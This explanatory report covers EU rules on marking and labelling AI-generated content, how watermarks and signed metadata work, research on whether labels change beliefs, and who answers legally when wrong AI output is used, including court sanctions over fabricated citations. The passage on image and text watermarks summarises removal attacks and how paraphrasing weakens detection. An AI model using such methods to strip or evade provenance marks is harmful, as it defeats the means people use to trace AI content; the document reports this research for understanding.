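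An employer can also control where unreviewed output may go, which Naito's design does not cover. It might allow unreviewed drafts in a team's internal notes but not in letters to customers, contracts or medical records. Such a rule is easy to apply because people only have to check where the text is going. It can fail when someone later reuses the text elsewhere, for example when a manager copies an unchecked figure from the notes into a budget. An "unreviewed" label that stays on the text until a named person removes it would make this less likely, if people copy the label along with the figure.

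## When must AI-generated content be marked or labelled?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure that AI generated or altered content. This differs from a company's internal "unreviewed" label, which warns colleagues that nobody has checked a text. Marking puts a machine-readable signal in the content, such as a watermark or signed metadata. Labelling is a notice that people can see or hear.

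### Who has to do what

| Duty | Who bears it | Start date | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform people that they are dealing with an AI system | Supplier | 2 August 2026 | Cases where this is obvious |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video, and make the marks detectable | Supplier | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the EU market before 2 August | Standard editing and changes that barely alter the user's material |
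| Label deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | A less intrusive notice for obvious art, fiction and satire |
| Label text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Text that a competent person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the delay to December covered only the marking duty, and only for generative systems on the market or in service before 2 August. A chatbot launched in May that also makes pictures had to identify itself as AI from 2 August, but its supplier had until 2 December to start marking its output. The supplier of a similar chatbot launched in September had to mark its output from launch. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports that the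 grace period expired on the same day the EU began banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000.

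A chatbot has to identify itself clearly and visibly as AI by the first exchange. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The hospital's public chatbot therefore needs a clear notice, and probably reminders in longer conversations because it gives health advice. The record summariser probably doesn't need a notice, since only trained staff use it and they know it is AI.

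If an employee of the online shop properly reviews the email assistant's draft and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee, and no notice is necessary. If the assistant sends replies by itself, it must identify itself as AI and name the shop it acts for. The duty is less clear when an employee clicks "approve" without reading the draft, but the guidelines warn suppliers not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure.

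The marking duty depends on how much the tool changes its input. A meeting tool's summary must be marked, but its transcript need not be, because transcription only turns speech into text. Grammar corrections and translations are exempt, but a paraphrase that changes the style and meaning must be marked. Source code is outside the duty, so a tool that only suggests code has nothing to mark.

The Act defines a deepfake as a generated or altered image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. It doesn't matter whether anyone meant to deceive. A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff counts, as does an advertising picture that makes a product look better than it is, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly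 exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can also be a deepfake.

Private individuals don't have to label the deepfakes they make for personal purposes, even if they post them on social media. The supplier still has to mark the file. A platform that only carries other people's content has no labelling duty under the AI Act either, although the Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels. A separate EU law requires very large platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure.

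### How marks work and what removes them

**Signed metadata** is a record attached to a file. An image generator computes a short fingerprint of the picture, adds a statement that AI made it, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and whether the picture has changed since. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, describes Google's work to spread C2PA, an industry standard for such records.

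Provenance metadata is easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it. Platforms may also remove it or fail to show it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign of the video's origin, and it put this in the description.

**Image watermarks** are part of the picture itself. Software makes tiny changes to pixels throughout the image, and a detector looks for the pattern these changes form. Because the pattern covers the whole picture, it can survive compression, cropping and screenshots.

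Deliberate removal is much harder to resist. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added random noise to watermarked pictures and had an AI model rebuild them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by one particularly resilient method, while simpler attacks removed no more than 3%. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner described UnMarker, an attack that also works on watermarks built into a picture's overall structure. It cut the best detection rate for those watermarks to 43%. These tests predate the EU deadline, and suppliers may have adopted stronger methods since.

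**Text watermarks** work through the choice of words. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary in two before picking each new token. It then makes tokens from one group, the favoured ones, slightly more likely. If the two groups are the same size, ordinary human writing will contain favoured tokens about half the time. For a text of T tokens, of which G are favoured, the detector calculates:

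z = (2G − T) ÷ √T

A higher z means that chance is less likely to explain the number of favoured tokens. If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, z is 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. If 26 of 40 are favoured, the share is the same, but z is only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 25 would score that high. Short texts are therefore hard to identify reliably.

Rewriting weakens the signal. If someone replaces half the words in the 200-token text, about 115 favoured tokens remain and z falls to 2.1. Matching the original level of confidence would take about 800 tokens of similarly edited text. In tests of their own method, Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect the watermark after people had heavily paraphrased the text, but needed about 800 tokens on average. A watermark may therefore still be detectable in a long report after editing that would make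 it undetectable in a short email.

Anthropic has announced that future Claude models will watermark their text. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the watermark adds no hidden characters and can't be traced to a person, organisation or conversation. It indicates how likely Claude is to have helped write a text. Some critics argued that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. After discussions with major suppliers, the threshold was 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which is longer than many fake reviews and scam messages.

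Suppliers must also give people a way to detect their marks and understand the result. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that people who receive a generated picture from a friend learn nothing from a hidden mark, because only software can read it. The guidelines don't solve this problem, because they treat the moment a person decides to check as the "first exposure", so a supplier can comply even if hardly anyone checks.

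Marks are more useful to platforms and newsrooms, which can scan files automatically and show a visible label. But a missing mark is little evidence that content wasn't AI-generated, because someone may have removed the mark or used a downloaded model with watermarking switched off.

### Text on matters of public interest

The labelling duty for text applies only when the text is published to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The European Commission interprets public interest broadly, to include politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety, and economic or scientific developments that people might debate.

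A publisher doesn't need a label if two further conditions hold. The first is human review or editorial control. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text, including its factual accuracy. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including factual accuracy and the reliability of sources. Checking the spelling, automated review, a quick approval or simply having an editorial policy isn't enough.

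The second condition is editorial responsibility, meaning that a person or organisation has ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. Readers should be able to find that person or organisation's identity and contact details easily.

Here is how the rule applies to four texts written with AI.

| Text | Does the labelling duty cover it? | What would remove the need for a label |
|---|---|---|
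| Internal memo | No, because the company hasn't published it | Nothing further is needed |
| Newspaper's summary of its article on a town council decision | Yes | An editor checks the substance, and the newspaper takes responsibility |
| Listed company's report for investors on its website | Yes | Qualified staff, such as compliance specialists, check the substance, and the company takes responsibility |
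| Self-published book on climate change | Yes | A competent person checks the substance, and someone takes responsibility |

The memo is exempt while it stays on the company's internal network, however important its subject. The memo may need a label if the company later posts it on its public website. The newspaper's case also depends on who can read the summary. If a reader asks a chatbot for a summary that only that reader sees, nobody has published it.

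The exception ends when AI makes a substantive change after sign-off, so the newspaper must review the new version or label it. For example, an editor might check the summary and then ask the AI tool to shorten it by a third. The shorter version could leave out a councillor's objection or turn a proposal into a decision. Correcting a spelling mistake wouldn't end the exception.

The company's report shows why it helps to record who checked what. A regulator could ask how the company knows that someone examined the substance. A record of corrected figures and the documents behind them would be much stronger evidence than a list of names with ticks beside them.

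The book is the hardest case. The guidelines don't require a reviewer other than the author, so a climate scientist could probably review their own book. An author who knows little about the subject would need help from someone who knows more. The online shop selling the book has no duty to check it. A fantasy novel wouldn't need a label, because it isn't meant to inform the public.

The exception depends on whether the content was reviewed, regardless of what the reviewer found. Even careful editors miss some errors, and one who misses a false figure can still publish without a label.

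### The code of practice and the status of the guidelines

To help companies comply, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June, drafted by independent experts (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Its first section covers marking and detection for suppliers, and its second covers labels for deployers. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally requires suppliers to use several layers of marking. This makes sense because the methods fail in different ways. For example, a screenshot removes metadata but may leave the watermark intact.

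European Commission (2026) records 266 signatories as of 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for suppliers and 219 the section for deployers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI (which makes Grok), Midjourney (an image generator) and DeepSeek (a Chinese company) are not listed, but they still have to obey the law for any system they offer in the EU.

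The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU governments, judged the code adequate. Regulators will therefore focus on whether signatories follow it, and may reduce a company's fine for commitments it has carried out. A company that hasn't signed must show by other means that it complies. The Commission expects such a company to compare its measures with the code's, and warns that it may face more requests for information.

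In July the European Commission approved the content of the guidelines but did not formally adopt them. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) says they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted. But it gives no date for formal adoption, and it offers all of the EU's 24 official languages except Romanian. It therefore seems likely, but not certain, that the guidelines have been formally adopted. Article 50 applies either way. The guidelines are not binding even after adoption, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

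### China and California

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Suppliers must add visible or audible labels to content that could mislead people, and record its origin in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for this information and show whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. People who post generated content must declare it. The EU's AI Act places few such duties on platforms and private users, so China's approach should help labels reach more viewers. But it also requires platforms to judge content that has no reliable mark, so they may wrongly label genuine photographs.

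California's AI Transparency Act is narrower. It covers images, video and audio but not text, and applies to suppliers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. These suppliers must include hidden disclosures, let users add visible ones, and provide a free detection tool. An amendment signed in October 2025 postponed the start from January to August 2026. From January 2027, it also requires large platforms to show users available information about a file's origin. This would partly answer Ball's objection, because people could see the information without finding a separate detector.

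### Do labels change what people believe?

In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants seemed to assume that AI had done all the work, even though the label could also describe an article that a journalist wrote with some help from AI.

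Labelling AI-generated messages may not make them less persuasive. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy. Some participants were told that an AI expert had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages shifted views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their views or how accurate they thought the message was.

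The two results are compatible. A headline gives readers little information, so its origin may influence their judgement, whereas an argument gives them reasons to consider. Both experiments measured immediate reactions to a small amount of text, and people who see labels every day may stop noticing them. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that people engage significantly less with media when they know that AI generated it, but they can still believe a post they don't engage with.

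One objection to labels is that they don't show whether the content is accurate. This matters less for deepfakes, because someone watching a video of a politician taking a bribe mainly wants to know whether it happened, and a label showing that AI made the video largely answers that. But the viewer has to see the label, and an anonymous forger is unlikely to add one. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the new rules can improve accountability but can't by themselves deal with wider threats such as foreign interference.

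The objection is stronger for text, because readers can't judge whether an article is correct by whether AI wrote it. Suppose a weather service publishes an accurate storm warning that AI wrote and nobody reviewed. EU law requires a label, but if readers react as Altay and Gilardi's participants did, some will take the warning less seriously. The service can avoid the label by having a qualified official check and approve the warning before publication. The exception for reviewed text therefore encourages checking, which improves accuracy more than the label does.

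The exception also gives the label some meaning. If publishers use it whenever they can, a label on a news article will usually mean that nobody competent has checked the text. But readers can't rely on this, because cautious publishers may label reviewed articles too. A notice such as "Written with AI and not checked by an editor" would be more useful than "AI-generated", and a publisher that did check the text could name who checked it.

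## Who answers for a wrong output that gets used?

A publisher that names whoever checked a text also makes it easier to decide who should answer for a mistake in it. Most organisations that rely on a wrong output can correct it quietly, but lawyers rarely can, because their opponents have strong reason to check their citations and judges deal with fabrications in public decisions. Court cases therefore provide the best record of errors that got past checking and of who was held responsible for them.

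### From one airline case to 2,334

In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca, filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases, but Mata's lawyers kept defending them. In June, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. He found that they had acted in bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Castel did not object to lawyers using AI as such.

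Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a database of similar decisions since April 2025. He generally includes a decision only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content an AI system made up, though he includes some in which the court discussed suspected AI use without confirming it. The database covers invented cases, misdescribed cases and false quotations, and it includes decisions about people other than lawyers. A German court reduced an expert witness's fee to zero over fabricated material, and Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations.

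*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

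An entry doesn't necessarily mean anyone was punished. In October, Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. In 158 of the 587, someone had to pay money. The median amount was $3,000 and the maximum was about $110,000. These amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

By 23 November 2026 the database held 2,334 cases, and the number per quarter had been falling all year.

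| Quarter of 2026 | Cases | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 462 | 5.1 |
| Second | 435 | 4.8 |
| Third | 376 | 4.1 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 | 2.2 |

Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, and he largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall. His explanation is plausible, since a tool that searches a legal database before answering is less likely to invent a precedent.

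But some of the fall may come from delays in recording. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, no more than 117 of those can be from the fourth quarter, so Charlotin must have added at least 33 older decisions. The backlog can be much larger. Ochsner reported 712 cases in December 2025, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, but subtracting this year's cases from the current total leaves 944 from before 2026. Charlotin must have added about 230 of them after Ochsner's count, though some may date from later that December. The third-quarter figure would have to rise by 86, or 23%, to match the first quarter's present figure. The fall up to September is therefore probably real, but the steep drop since then is at least partly due to recording delays.

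Courts also take months to rule, so a fall in decisions this autumn may reflect filings from the spring or earlier.

Errors may also have become harder to notice. A mistake enters the database only if someone spots it, a court writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, but a real case cited for a point it doesn't support can get past an opponent who never opens it. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. An opponent who benefits from a needless concession has no reason to point it out to the judge, so such mistakes will hardly ever appear in the database.

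British experience gives less reason for optimism. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) recalls that in February 2025 he knew of only two or three UK cases and expected better technology to solve the problem soon. His collection reached 100 entries in October 2026. By his provisional count, 64% involved people without a lawyer and 18% lawyers or their firms. Lee also includes suspected and disputed errors, so his total isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's.

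### The chair of the AI subcommittee

On 22 January 2026, Richard Rollo of the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to help draft and shorten his arguments. He gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself.

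Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. Rollo filed a corrected version the next day, but he had only removed the quotation marks from the false statements and left the statements in. According to one of them, Delaware courts recognise that people who run a company nearly always have financial interests aligned with it. The case he cited for this is about someone using company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain the idea.

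Rollo then complained that the other side should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations. In the 1 July order, she told Rollo and the firm to explain in sworn statements why she should not sanction them. Rollo had to say who entered the prompts, how his team checked the citations, and why he kept the false propositions. The firm had to describe its AI policies and how it told him about them.

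Will gave her decision on 13 November. She ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 out of his own pocket and did not sanction the firm.

The difference comes from two parts of the court's Rule 11. Under the first, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that existing law supports its arguments, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. Will had explained in July that a lawyer can't delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. Rollo had signed without checking and left the falsehoods in his first correction. He later accepted full responsibility. Will didn't order Rollo to take a course on AI ethics, because Rollo had already completed several and led training at the firm.

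Under the second part, a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. Since July 2025, the firm had made experienced lawyers responsible for checking that AI output was accurate and complete. By the time Rollo filed the brief, over 200 of its staff had taken its AI ethics training. Will accepted these safeguards as exceptional circumstances.

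Her decision gives other firms a reason to write policies and train people, and it avoids punishing a firm because one lawyer ignored its rules. But a policy and a training record are easy to produce, and neither shows whether lawyers check their work. Rollo was also leading the firm's trial of the tool, so his failure was partly a failure of the firm's supervision. A court could ask for stronger evidence, such as records of spot checks on filings before they go out.

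Other courts have divided the blame differently. Castel held the firm in *Mata* jointly responsible. The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025) reports that a firm with more than 1,600 lawyers agreed to pay a lender's full legal fees after filing a motion with fabricated citations in a hospital's bankruptcy case. In a patent case, the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed false filings had broken the rule, but it penalised four in proportion to their roles and released the fifth from further sanctions. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal judge in Delaware similarly found three lawyers in breach and fined two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

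A signature therefore makes a lawyer answerable for the whole document, while the size of the penalty depends more on what the lawyer did.

### What a lawyer has to check

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, explained in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers have to understand the tools they use, protect clients' confidential information and check outputs before relying on them. Law firm managers must set clear policies on how the tools may be used. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their professional rules on the ABA's model rules.

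Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. That is sensible, since a spelling correction needs less checking than a list of precedents. But a lawyer can't work out how much checking is enough without the evidence on failure rates that Williams found to be missing. Judges end up deciding how much was needed after something has gone wrong, when the answer looks obvious.

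At least for citations, lawyers clearly have to open each case and compare it with the brief. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) quotes lawyers who had looked up every cited case in a legal database and confirmed that it was real and relevant. They hadn't compared the quotations with the decisions word for word, and some of the quotations were false.

Buying a specialist tool doesn't remove the duty. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the publisher of the Westlaw legal database. According to Vaquill, the court observed that a tool can make errors even when a trusted legal publisher backs it. The Third Circuit ruled in a 2026 decision, which the District of Delaware quotes, that people using AI must still "strictly adhere to all rules of professional conduct".

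Appeals courts also give great weight to what lawyers do once someone finds a mistake. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she used AI to draft most or all of a brief, did not verify it, and was not forthcoming when the court asked her about it. The court said it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been more open. In June, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose its source.

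Some lawyers have done the opposite. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations, then told the court he had submitted a draft by mistake and did not mention AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports on a Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 fabrications. By contrast, AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* notes that the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April for a filing full of AI errors.

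Courts have good reason to be more lenient with lawyers who admit a fabricated citation at once, because the error then wastes only a few hours, while defending it forces the court and the other side to investigate. But leniency for those who confess does not address errors that nobody notices.

Lawyers might one day face claims for not using AI. Steptoe's *Courts Are Sanctioning Lawyers Who Use AI Carelessly* reports that a British legal taskforce warned in July that lawyers who refuse to use it at all could be liable. A client might argue that a competent lawyer would have used AI to search 50,000 documents and found the one that mattered. No comparable line of court decisions supports such claims yet, so this risk is much less certain than the risk of filing an invented case.

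### Clients who pay and customers who ask

Outside the courts, the person who receives a wrong output often has only a contract to rely on, or the general law of negligence.

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model, and Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

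A partial refund is a reasonable remedy if the recommendations were sound. But the client had paid for evidence as well as advice, and a reader who finds invented sources can't easily tell which conclusions depend on them. Neither Deloitte's staff nor the department caught the errors before publication. An outsider caught them because he knew the field. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) described similar fabrications in a KPMG publication in June.

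The department had its own experts and could have checked the report before using it. Jake Moffatt was in a much weaker position. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. He bought tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

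Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument in February 2024. A company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

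The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that:

- Air Canada owed him a duty of care;
- the answer was untrue or misleading;
- the airline had been careless in giving it;
- he had reasonably relied on it;
- he had lost money as a result.

The chatbot's link to the correct policy was Air Canada's best defence. But the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees.

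The decision doesn't bind other courts. The airline didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have used generative AI, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Nobody at Air Canada saw the answer before Moffatt acted on it, so the airline could not blame a careless employee. The rules require lawyers to check the briefs they file, but a customer who believes a company's chatbot has usually done nothing wrong.

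### Contracts, indemnities and insurance

An organisation that has to pay for a wrong output may try to recover the money from the supplier or an insurer, but under the usual arrangements it bears most of the loss itself.

| Who | Whom they may have to answer to | What usually limits this |
|---|---|---|
| The employee who used the output | Their employer and, for some professions, a court or regulator | Employers generally bear outsiders' claims for mistakes staff make at work |
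| The employer | Clients, customers and anyone else the mistake harms | The terms of its own contracts, and consumer law, which may override them |
| The supplier | Its business customers, under contract | Disclaimers of accuracy, a cap on damages, and narrow indemnities |
| The insurer | The organisation that bought the policy | Exclusions, including new ones for generative AI |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered business customers indemnities for generated content. These mainly cover claims that an output infringes copyright or other intellectual property. A customer can lose the protection by, for example, switching off the supplier's filters or deliberately copying a protected work. The indemnities don't normally cover losses from a wrong figure in a report or an invented court case. Suppliers can estimate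 the copyright risk because it depends largely on how they trained and filtered the model. The cost of a wrong answer depends on what the customer does with it, which suppliers can't control.

Even when a supplier is liable, its contract usually limits the amount. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, puts the usual cap at 12 months of fees. Suppose the online shop pays £200 a month for a public chatbot, and the chatbot tells 900 customers that they have 60 days to return goods instead of 30. If honouring that promise costs an average of £20 per customer, the shop loses £18,000 and could recover at most £2,400 from the supplier. To recover anything, it would have to show that the supplier had broken the contract, which is difficult if the contract warns that answers may be wrong.

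A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small one generally has to accept the standard terms. Limiting what the chatbot can promise would therefore protect a small customer better than the contract does.

Insurance has become less dependable too. Since 1 January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies mostly cover injuries, property damage, and claims such as defamation. The exclusion is optional, so two shops with similar chatbots may have different cover. A consultancy that gives bad advice would usually need professional liability insurance, which may have its own exclusions. Lawyers' policies often exclude fines, so Rollo's firm probably could not have claimed for his.

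The same article cites research finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978%, or nearly elevenfold, between 2021 and 2025. The starting point was very low because ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021. The figure covers every kind of dispute, including copyright, so it is a poor measure of how often people sue over wrong answers.

### Can the injured person sue the supplier?

Few courts have ruled against suppliers for ordinary mistakes. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist using ChatGPT had received the false claim that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that it was untrue and never published it. The judge relied partly on this and partly on warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A court might decide differently if the user had believed the claim and Walters had lost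 work because of it.

The families who sued Character.AI and Google argued that a chatbot can be a defective product, but several of those cases settled before any final judgment on the question.

Suppose the hospital's public chatbot tells a patient with diabetes to take her normal dose of insulin while fasting for a blood test. She follows the advice and collapses. By the reasoning in the Air Canada case, she would have a good claim against the hospital, because the answer came from its website and she had no reason to doubt it.

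The hospital could then seek compensation from the supplier, but the cap on damages would limit how much it could recover. If the chatbot ran on Claude, the supplier could also object that the hospital had broken Claude's usage policy by letting the chatbot answer without a qualified person's review. The hospital's insurer might also refuse to pay if the insurance policy excluded generative AI.

The patient could try to sue the supplier directly, since the supplier's contract with the hospital doesn't normally take away her rights. In the EU, a new product liability law will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so people injured by a defect won't have to prove that the maker was careless. But under the law's introduction, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied that distinction,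 under the older law, to a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that bad advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. The supplier would compare its chatbot's answer to that column, while the patient would argue that software designed to answer medical questions had malfunctioned.
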